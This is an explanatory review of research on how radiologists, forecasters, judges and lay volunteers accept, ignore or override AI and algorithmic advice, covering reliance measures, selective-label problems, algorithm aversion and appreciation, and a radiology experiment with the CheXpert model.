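# How professionals accept, ignore and override AI recommendations in medicine and forecasting

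## What does it mean to accept, ignore or override an AI's advice?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system gives a recommendation, a score or a forecast about a case, and a person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist opens a chest scan on which software has marked a possible blood clot. A doctor orders a drug and a warning about the dose appears on the screen. A planner at a food company opens next month's sales forecast, which a statistical program has already filled in. Researchers use "AI" loosely to cover simple scoring rules, decades-old forecasting formulas, neural networks that classify images, and language models such as ChatGPT, which learn from text and answer questions in prose.

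In some fields the law requires a person to decide. Often the person also has contextual information that the software never receives, such as a patient's history or a planned sales promotion. Most of these systems are meant to achieve complementarity, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Whether that happens depends largely on what the person does when the two disagree.

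### How the advice arrives

Radiology has standard names for three ways of reading scans with AI. With AI as a concurrent reader, the radiologist sees the software's marks while reading the image. With AI as a second reader, the radiologist first reads the scan unaided, then switches the software on to catch anything missed. With AI as a first reader, the software goes through the images and the radiologist looks only at what it picked out. Many approved products work as second readers, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*. However, the European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, cites several studies of chest-scan software in which concurrent reading was faster than second reading, with very little loss of accuracy.

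In breast screening, software can read mammograms without advising anyone at first. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. The software can replace one of them, and a specialist arbitrates if it and the other radiologist differ. Some programmes have also tried having software clear the lowest-risk images by itself, which leaves no advice to override. The share it cleared ranged from 20% to 70% across the studies in the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*.

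AI advice can arrive as an alert that interrupts a professional's work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes a typical one at a large American hospital system, where software checks every scan ordered for a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. If the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious spot. If it detects nothing, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. A positive result therefore prompts the radiologist much more strongly than a negative one, and a count of how often radiologists "follow the AI" mixes the two together.

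Forecasters usually start from the machine's forecast and edit it, so a planner who does nothing has accepted it.

People also use an AI's advice differently depending on whether they see it before or after giving a provisional answer of their own. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews experiments that compared the two orders. People who saw the AI's answer first were faster and more confident, while those who had to answer first were 65% more likely to revise and followed wrong advice less often. Much of that work used paid online volunteers, and experts may behave differently.

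### Accepting, ignoring, overriding, adapting

Professionals accept an AI's advice when they follow it, override it when they consider it and decide against it, and ignore it when they decide without considering it. They adapt it when they keep part of it and change the rest.

Ignoring an AI's advice and overriding it can leave the same record. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), it makes little sense to speak of relying on advice unless the person has some prediction of their own and consults the AI's before deciding. Hospital logs seldom show whether either condition held. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had an unusually detailed log, which included how often each radiologist's cursor hovered over the alerts. Radiologists who hovered over about 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the software's clot findings, and so did those who hovered over about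 45%. The researchers interpret this as two kinds of disagreement, passive bypass and active vetting. That is a reasonable guess, although cursor movement is a crude measure of attention.

People usually adapt advice that comes in several parts or as a number. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers of mammograms could validate a mark made by the first reader (a person or the AI), dismiss it, or add their own marks. When the advice is a number, researchers compute the *weight of advice*, which is how far the person moves from their own estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a planner's own guess is 100 crates, the program's forecast is 140 and the final figure is 110, the weight is 0.25.

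Acceptance is also easy to confuse with agreement. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran a trial in a Wisconsin county court where the judge saw a computed risk score and a bail recommendation for about half of arrested people, chosen at random. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9% when the judge did not. The first figure therefore overstates how often the judge accepted the advice, because most of that agreement would have occurred anyway. The recommendation changed roughly one decision in eighteen.

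A worse problem with the override rate is that two people with the same rate can differ greatly in accuracy, as Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) show with a calculation in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. In their experiment, each participant judged 12 loan applications, and the AI's recommendation was right for 8. A participant who follows the AI on 8 loans and overrides it on 4 gets all 12 decisions right if the overrides fall on the AI's four mistakes, but only 4 right (33%) if they fall on four of its correct recommendations.

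On a yes-or-no question, every override either corrects an error or creates one. Final accuracy is therefore the AI's accuracy, plus the share of cases that overrides corrected, minus the share they made wrong. The override rate is the sum of those two shares, so it doesn't show whether overrides improved accuracy. A doctor who dismisses nearly every alert may be doing a good job if nearly all the alerts are pointless, and a radiologist who never overrides may be passing on every mistake the software makes.

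### The four outcomes of a case

What one needs to know instead is who was right in each case before the person saw the advice. For a yes-or-no question there are four possibilities. Here they are for 100 invented cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 70 | 10 |
| **Person wrong** | 15 | 5 |

Working alone, the person gets 80 of 100 cases right and the AI gets 85. In 75 cases they give the same answer, right or wrong, and the person has no reason to change it. Accepting or overriding the AI's advice affects the score only in the other 25. Someone who always chose the right answer in those 25 would get 95 cases right, the most possible by choosing between the two answers, because both are wrong in 5 of the cases where they agree.

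Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed the two measures that much of the field now uses. Relative AI reliance measures uptake of correct advice, and relative self-reliance measures resistance to wrong advice.

*a* (uptake) = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

*r* (resistance) = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

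Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, there is no way to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. They also require the person to give a first answer before seeing the advice. Without it, a wrong final answer that matches wrong advice could mean that the advice led the person to abandon the right answer, or that they would have made the same mistake alone.

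Studies define these terms differently, which affects their results. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 10 used an older scheme, which counts every wrong answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. Under a stricter definition, over-reliance (or automation bias) is following wrong advice when one's own judgement or the available evidence was right. Under-reliance (or automation neglect) is giving advice less weight than its accuracy deserves.

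In the invented example, the pair scores 70 + 15*a* + 10*r*. To beat the person alone, 15*a* must exceed 10(1 − *r*), meaning the advice must correct more errors than it causes. Beating the AI alone is harder, because the number of AI errors the person catches, 10*r*, must exceed the number of good recommendations they reject, 15(1 − *a*). To do this, someone with perfect resistance still needs an uptake above one third. If uptake and resistance are equal, both must be above 0.6.

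Suppose *a* and *r* are both 0.64, about what Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured in dermatology physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. The pair then scores 70 + 9.6 + 6.4 = 86. This achieves complementarity by one case in a hundred and misses nine more that the pair could have gained. Complementarity is relatively easy to reach here because the two are nearly equal in skill, and it would be considerably harder with a much stronger AI.

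Uptake and resistance have to be read together, because a person can have high resistance just by being stubborn, or high uptake just by being docile. Someone who switches at random in a share *s* of disagreements has *a* = *s* and *r* = 1 − *s*, which add up to 1 whatever *s* is. In the example, that person scores 80 + 5*s*, which is between the scores of the person alone and the AI alone. Only a sum above 1 shows some ability to tell good advice from bad.

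By this test, Schemmer and colleagues' first result looks weaker than they claim. Their 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing the AI's verdict. Among those who saw no explanation with the verdict, uptake was 30% and resistance 72%, and the researchers concluded that people could to a high degree recognise wrong advice. But a resistance of 72% means that participants switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice (30%), so they were mostly just reluctant to switch.

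This arithmetic treats all errors alike, but medicine does not. A missed clot can kill, while a false alarm means unnecessary blood thinner and a bad night for the patient. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) model a radiologist who acts when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. A radiologist who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm will act on any chance of disease above 20%. Such a radiologist may override an AI's "no" while agreeing with its estimate of the probability, and a simple count of right and wrong answers will often score the override as a mistake.

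### How anyone knows who was right

All of this requires a reference standard, the answer against which researchers score both the person and the AI. For a sales or weather forecast, researchers can mostly wait and see what happens, although sales understate demand if the shop runs out of stock. In medicine, someone has to construct the standard. The consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* distinguish labels that come from experts' judgement, from instruments, such as a blood test for heart damage, and from proxies, such as the cost of someone's care used as a measure of their need for it. All three kinds can be biased.

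Agarwal and colleagues used a panel of five chest radiologists, each with at least ten years' experience, to decide which conditions 324 patients had. Each panelist gave a probability for each condition, and a condition counted as present if the average was above one half. Biopsies or scans would be better, but many chest conditions have no definitive test. An enlarged heart, for example, shows up only on imaging, in surgery or at autopsy. They say that "accuracy" in their study means agreement with this panel, so a radiologist who sees something the panel missed is marked wrong.

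For drug alerts there may be no diagnosis to check, so reviewers judge the override itself. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* collects studies in which pharmacists, doctors and nurses reviewed patients' charts to see whether the stated reason for an override was valid, for instance that the patient had already tolerated the drug. This shows whether the doctor had a decent reason, but not whether the patient came to harm.

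The truth often becomes known only for cases that people chose to test or treat. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Medical statisticians had worried about the same problem for decades under the name verification bias. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes how lopsided the resulting data are, drawing on experience with a small-loans company. The company could check whether borrowers repaid when loan officers had approved loans the AI would have refused, but not when officers had refused loans the AI would have approved, because those loans were never made.

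The known cases can be a misleading guide to the unknown ones. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to find blocked heart arteries from electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), using patients whose doctors had sent them for an invasive test. Among tested patients, the models scored 0.74 to 0.77 on a scale where 1 means the model ranks every sick patient above every well one and 0.5 is chance. Among untested patients, they scored 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting death and other serious heart events within 30 days, so patients the models rated safer tended to do worse.

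This happens because a patient with a normal-looking ECG gets the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as the symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal trace is therefore associated with disease, and the models learned this association even though it doesn't hold for other patients. The comparison is imperfect because untested patients had no diagnosis and a substitute outcome was used for them, but the paper's simulations reproduce the effect without that complication.

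Overrides are especially hard to judge, because an override often prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. When a radiologist rejects the software's clot finding, the patient usually gets neither treatment nor another scan. Of 35,896 patients in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' records whose first scan went through the software, only 3.8% had another scan within 30 days, and those were presumably the patients someone was still concerned about.

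### What experiments and field records can show

Measuring uptake and resistance requires a professional's first answer without the advice, which only an experiment can readily supply. There are several ways to get it, all with drawbacks. Agarwal and colleagues used three with their 227 radiologists. In one, each radiologist read some patients with the AI's predictions and different patients without them. This gives a clean average effect but doesn't show how the same radiologist would have read the same patient unaided. In another, radiologists read every patient under all conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. In the third, they read each patient first without the AI and then with it, so the effect of the advice can't be separated from the effect of a second look.

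Judging by experiments on the order of advice, asking people for a first answer may also change the behaviour under study. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of 22 studies did this, and that 20 of 22 tested people without expertise in the task. Most published rates of uptake and resistance therefore describe non-experts who had already given their own answer. Studies of professionals are artificial in other ways. They use past cases, so mistakes can't harm the patients, and their samples often contain far more disease than a clinic sees, as in the cancer-enriched mammogram study, which may make readers more willing to believe a mark.

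Field records cover real patients and real consequences, and can run for years, but they lack the professional's unaided answer and usually the truth for many of the cases. Randomising which cases come with advice, as in the Wisconsin court, makes up for much of this. The judge can err by releasing someone who then offends, which the court observes, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would not have offended without it, which the court cannot observe. Nobody knows how many defendants would have offended if released, but random assignment makes their share the same, on average, with and without the advice, so it cancels when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore show that the recommendations barely changed the judge's error rate, without knowing the rate itself. For the algorithm acting alone, they could give only upper and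 lower limits. The method also cannot measure uptake and resistance, because the judge decided each defendant's case either with the advice or without it.

Without randomisation, even a large change in behaviour can be hard to interpret. In records studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists rejected 30% of the software's clot findings in the first year and 12% by the second. The radiologists may have learned from later evidence that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. The researchers say their data fit both explanations.

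## Do people distrust algorithms or defer to them?

The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' records rejected the software's findings less often as they got used to it. In the best-known laboratory experiments on the subject, experience had the opposite effect. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 lab volunteers and online workers. People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when the model had just outperformed them. Researchers now use "algorithm aversion" to mean preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's when the algorithm is at least as accurate.

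### Watching a model make mistakes

In three of the studies, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They used eight facts about a real past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast the applicant's class percentile on a measure that combined grades, classmates' respect and later job success. In the other two studies, they ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. The model used the same facts as the participants, whose errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in the airline task.

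Four of the studies began with 10 or 15 practice forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see their own forecasts next to the true answers, see the model's, see both, or skip the practice. Everyone then chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus. In the first study, participants chose either themselves or the model for all ten bonus forecasts and earned a dollar for each one within five percentiles of the truth. In one study, participants chose between the model and an earlier participant instead of themselves. The remaining study showed everyone both sets of forecasts and varied how the bonus worked.

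Most people who had not seen the model perform bet on it, while most who had seen it bet on the human. The exception was one of the airline studies, where people who had not seen the model split about evenly. The paper's statistical tests imply that, in the first study, people who saw both the model and the human perform were about 40 percentage points less likely to choose the model than people who never saw it perform. The gap was about 23 points when the alternative was another participant, and roughly 13 and 15 points in the airline studies. Of the 741 people who saw both perform, 610 (83%) saw the model win. These 610 people still chose it less often than people who hadn't seen it, though in one study the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

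Dietvorst and colleagues think that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake. A driver might forgive their own bad detour but stop using a satnav that suggested the same one. The confidence ratings fit this. In the first study, people who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at about 3 out of 5, compared with about 2.5 for those who had. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that varied what people saw, but seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one.

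Part of this may have a less psychological explanation, which is that people began by expecting far too much of the model. In the first study, those who skipped the practice round guessed that the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time and that they would do so 37% of the time. Judging by the bonuses, the true figures were about 18% and 14%. Among people who had watched the model forecast, the guess for it was 28%, and among those who had seen their own results, the guess for themselves was 27%. Feedback made people more realistic about both forecasters, but expectations of the model fell more because they had started further above its actual performance.

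That can't fully explain the results, because many people bet against their own stated beliefs. In the first study, people who had seen how both they and the model performed still expected the model to hit the target more often than they would (37% against 32%). Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. In one airline study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, only 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform, and 55% if they had.

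Dietvorst has since tested another explanation with Soaham Bharti, in experiments described by Chicago Booth. They argue that the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels bigger than the difference between being off by 10 and by 12, so people like a forecaster with some chance of being nearly perfect, even if some of its forecasts are terrible. People also tend to think a human has that chance. When the researchers made outcomes less predictable, more participants chose their own forecasts, although the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy. This explanation would help explain why aversion was stronger in the admissions task, where the model's forecasts correlated 0.53 with the outcomes, than in the airline task, where the correlation was 0.92. However, the tasks also differed in their volunteers and number of paid forecasts, and in the airline studies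 every group thought the model was more likely than a human to be exactly right.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

Participants in these studies had to bet on the model's forecasts entirely or not at all. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let some participants adjust the forecasts. Participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and the researchers told them all that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts and 76% when they could move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

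How far people could adjust a model's forecasts made little difference to whether they chose to use it. In a second experiment, with 816 online participants, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 5 or 10 percentiles and 68% when the limit was 2. On average, people used only about half to two-thirds of the adjustment they were allowed.

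Nearly all the benefit came from getting people to use the model in the first place. In a third experiment, participants chose a method after a practice round. The average error was 17.9 percentiles for those who adjusted the model within the 10-point limit, 18.2 for those who left it alone, 20.3 for those who adjusted it without a limit, and 24.5 for those who ignored it. The difference between the first two could easily be chance. Because participants chose for themselves, the groups aren't strictly comparable. But people randomly offered limited adjustment also made smaller errors than those offered unlimited adjustment.

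Some kinds of freedom to change a model's forecasts made people more willing to use it without making them more accurate. In an earlier draft, Dietvorst and colleagues report the same experiment with the airline task. Permission to overrule any 10 of 20 forecasts raised the share choosing the model from 47% to 77%, but this group's forecasts were no better than those of people who couldn't change any, because the group made large changes.

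The reluctance is also probably not specific to algorithms. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people another participant's forecasts instead of the model's. Letting people make small adjustments to the forecasts raised the share who chose the other participant's from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%. People seem to dislike handing over a decision completely, whether to a person or an algorithm.

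*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals, and again found that people were more willing to use the model when they could change its forecasts. Showing some participants graphs of how the model used temperature, time of day and the other inputs had no significant effect on whether they chose it. Of the 68 participants who beat the model over 20 predictions, 67 had access to its forecasts. That is some sign that people could correct its mistakes, although anyone who makes small changes to a good forecast will sometimes beat it by luck.

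### The opposite result

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked in *Algorithm appreciation* whether people take advice differently when they think it comes from an algorithm. Their main measure was the weight of advice, how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two.

In the first experiment, 202 people estimated the weight of a man in a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of earlier participants. The researchers told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the "algorithm" label and 0.30 with the "people" label, so someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would typically have moved to 152 in the first case and to 149 in the second.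 The label made a similar difference in other tasks:

| Task | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Person's weight, from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' positions in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Whether one stranger would find another attractive | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Person's weight again, student sample | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and colleagues call this "algorithm appreciation", meaning that people give more weight to advice when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. The team asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of decision-making, to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers predicted the reverse.

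In the first photograph experiment, the word "algorithm" had about as much effect as describing a human adviser as high-quality would have had. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

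However, people can favour an algorithm over a person and still rely on it too little. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, some people received one randomly chosen person's estimate and others received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. The best policy is roughly to average a single stranger's estimate with one's own, a weight of 0.5, but to adopt the combined estimate of 314 people almost entirely. People gave the stranger's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they favoured the algorithm but fell further short of the best weight for it.

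The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and an average of 0.45 can come from a mix of people who accepted everything and people who accepted nothing. It also doesn't depend on whether the advice was good. The advice in the photograph experiment was one pound off, so any movement towards it tended to help, and the experiment could not have detected over-reliance.

### Why the results differ

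The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. None of Logg and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm perform, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also mostly favoured the model or were indifferent until they saw it perform. When Logg and colleagues reused Dietvorst and colleagues' airline task without a practice round, 66% of participants bet on the algorithm over themselves. When the alternative was another participant, 88% bet on the algorithm.

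This 22-point difference shows that some apparent distrust of algorithms is confidence in one's own judgment. That can't account for all of the aversion, because in the 2015 studies seeing the model perform also put people off it when the alternative was a stranger's forecast. Being the forecaster seems to matter more for people's initial preference, while seeing the algorithm err seems to explain why they change their minds.

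Nearly all of these experiments measured a single decision or round of advice, while someone who works with a tool sees it succeed and fail many times. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* describes five preregistered studies with 1,351 people. Experienced participants tended to recommend whichever option was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. If professionals do the same, they will come to trust a tool that is usually slightly better than a colleague but occasionally disastrous, and they could just as easily come to trust a human adviser with the same record.

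People's preference also depends on the task. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 people. They propose that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't need to be tailored to the individual. When both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect. When either was missing, they favoured humans by 0.50, a moderate one. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales but are reluctant to rely on it for diagnosing skin cancer, even where it is at least as good as a doctor.

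This is a reasonable summary of a messy literature, but it doesn't fit every result. Predicting whom a stranger would be attracted to seems to call for attention to the individual, yet Logg and colleagues' participants still preferred the algorithm. A person's role probably matters too. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who sees résumé screening as impersonal while the applicants see it as very personal. A dermatologist and a patient may differ in the same way over how personal it is to assess a mole.

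Logg and colleagues found that their effect disappeared only among experts. They gave the same four questions to 301 online participants and 70 professionals in American national security. One question used the photograph. The other three asked for the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'.

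The evidence that discounting advice made the professionals less accurate is weak, because it rests on three forecasts. One piece of advice was also badly wrong, giving a 12% chance of sanctions that were then imposed. The evidence that they discounted all advice is stronger. The discounting isn't algorithm aversion, because they gave no more weight to advice from the human forecasters.

### What the newer reviews add, including on language models

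Recent work has not settled whether people distrust algorithms or defer to them. *In Praise of Computation* reports that, in diverse settings, people choosing between a human and an algorithm split about equally. When they learned something about the algorithm, many shifted towards it and many others did not. Another large meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents*, covers more than 119,000 people. Like Qin and colleagues' review, it treats the AI's capability as one of the main influences on acceptance.

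A more useful distinction may be between judging advice and acting on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis on generative AI. People generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but there was no significant difference when they only evaluated what an adviser had written. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. Qin and colleagues similarly found that people showed more appreciation of AI in what they said about it than in what they did. Surveys of how much professionals trust AI may therefore overstate how readily they follow it.

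In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by around 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. ChatGPT's advice averaged 525 words a conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and it gave reasons more often.

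Yet the donations were about the same: £25.80 after talking to the language model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. This is probably because the two kinds of adviser recommended nearly the same thing. When they suggested an amount, it averaged £36.70 for the language model and £35.90 for the humans. The language model also affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, against 47% for human advisers, and people have little reason to change a plan when their adviser agrees with it.

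The study is too small to rule out a difference of several pounds. A donation also has no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow a language model's wrong advice. It does show that trusting an adviser is different from being influenced by one, so trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring how much people follow or resist advice.

### From volunteers to professionals

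In experiments on volunteers, researchers can change one thing at a time. They can show two people the same number and change only its stated source, or offer two people the same bet after only one has watched the model fail. These comparisons give strong evidence about cause, and hospitals and planning departments could rarely arrange them.

But in most of these experiments, following the algorithm was the right policy. In the admissions task, people's forecasts correlated only 0.16 with the outcomes, and the model had all the information they had. A radiologist, though, may be about as accurate as the software, and a sales planner may know about a promotion that the program doesn't, so their reluctance to follow it could be good judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues note that their own remedy, a tight limit on adjustments, may not help when forecasters know something important that the algorithm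 does not.

Volunteers in experiments usually chose one forecaster in advance for the whole round, whereas professionals decide case by case. The volunteers' choices therefore can't show whether someone would override the AI on the right cases. Weight of advice comes closer because it measures how much people revise a particular estimate, but researchers would have to compare it between good and bad advice to learn whether people could tell them apart.

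People also get feedback at different speeds. The volunteers in the 2015 studies saw the actual outcome seconds after each forecast. A sales planner sees it within weeks, while a radiologist may never learn what happened to a patient. If people distrust algorithms because they see them make mistakes, planners should distrust them more than radiologists do, and planners do adjust their programs' forecasts. But the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues also gave an AI's predictions too little weight, so seeing mistakes is unlikely to be the only cause.

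Kostopoulou (2026), in *Advice taking in medical decision making*, notes that clinicians often prefer their own judgement to statistical algorithms, but that no one has directly compared how they respond to human and algorithmic advice. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms when making clinical predictions. The other 69% may have distrusted algorithms, or may have been like the national security professionals, who gave little weight to anyone's advice. If doctors also give little weight to anyone's advice, telling them that a recommendation came from a respected colleague instead of a computer would do little to make them follow it.

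## What happens when radiologists are shown an AI's predictions?

In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 227 professional radiologists moved their judgements towards an AI's predictions when shown them, but became no more accurate, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. To find out why, the researchers compared the judgements that 68 of these radiologists made about the same patients with and without the predictions.

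### How the experiment worked

The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. For each chest condition on a list, it estimates the probability that the patient has it.

CheXpert works from the image alone. Radiologists usually also have contextual information, which here means the treating doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and lab results. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung could be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is the likely cause if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

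The radiologists saw the X-ray in every reading. The researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, the clinical history, both or neither. This two-by-two design let the researchers measure the effect of each and test whether having both is better than having one.

For each condition, the radiologist used a slider to estimate the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad conditions, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

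The researchers divided the radiologists among the three designs described earlier:

| Radiologists | Patients each | How they read them |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | 15 patients with each combination of information, no patient twice |
| 33 | 60 | Every patient with all four combinations, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | 50 | Every patient first without the AI's predictions, then with them |

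The 33 radiologists who came back for four sessions worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. The others were recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The two-week gaps between sessions seem to have worked, since radiologists shifted their assessments towards a prediction on the screen but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session.

Participants had reason to take the AI seriously. Before starting, they saw figures on its past accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. In a final survey, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Participants also seem to have made a normal effort, because they agreed with the reference standard as often as the Stanford radiologists who originally read the same scans.

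The five chest specialists who set this standard saw the clinical history as well as the X-ray. A radiologist's error is the gap between their stated probability and the panel's verdict (1 if the condition is present, 0 if it is absent). A radiologist who gives a 30% chance to a condition the panel judged absent has an error of 0.30.

### The AI was better than most radiologists but didn't help them

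The researchers compared accuracy using the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of the AI's predictions and a radiologist's unaided judgement scored 0.88, so each contained information the other lacked.

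Radiologists who saw only the X-ray had an average error of 0.226. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's but raised their average error by 0.003, which is well within the range of chance. The study's margin of error rules out an average improvement of more than about 2%. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the predictions.

Clinical history cut the average error by 0.009, or 4.0%, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. The gain is small and less certain than the finding about the AI. It fell to 0.004 when the researchers counted only patients on whom the panel's verdict was clear, and to 0.002 when they corrected the radiologists' probabilities for over- or underconfidence. Either of these smaller gains could be due to chance. Combining the history with the AI's predictions brought no extra benefit.

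The AI's lead over the radiologists also depends on the reference standard. When the researchers replaced the panel with the average judgement of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% or 48% of radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. But across six alternative analyses, showing radiologists the AI's predictions never reduced their average error by more than 0.006.

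The AI's probabilities were also far too high. They averaged about 31% among the 159 radiologists' patients, while the panel found the conditions in about 15% of cases. A radiologist who took a prediction of 40% at face value would often have been misled. The area under the curve doesn't capture this problem because it measures only whether patients are ranked in the right order.

The flat average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it gave a probability below 20%, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range, where they also made more wrong decisions about follow-up. Predictions above 80% were too rare to say much about. The AI's predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure about a patient and hurt those who had been confident that the condition was absent.

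About 48% of the radiologists improved on average. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who will improve. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found larger gains among those who were better at judging their own accuracy.

### A model of how radiologists update

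When the AI was unsure, the radiologists did worse with its predictions than without them. Extra evidence never makes people do worse on average if they combine it correctly, so they must have been combining it badly. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' judgements with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 25% chance is odds of 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 0.33. New evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common that evidence is among patients with the condition as among patients without it. If a test result is three times as common among patients with the condition, odds of 0.33 become 1, which is a 50% chance.

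Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to give each piece of evidence a weight:

final log-odds = *d* × (log-odds from one's own reading) + *b* × (log of the AI's likelihood ratio)

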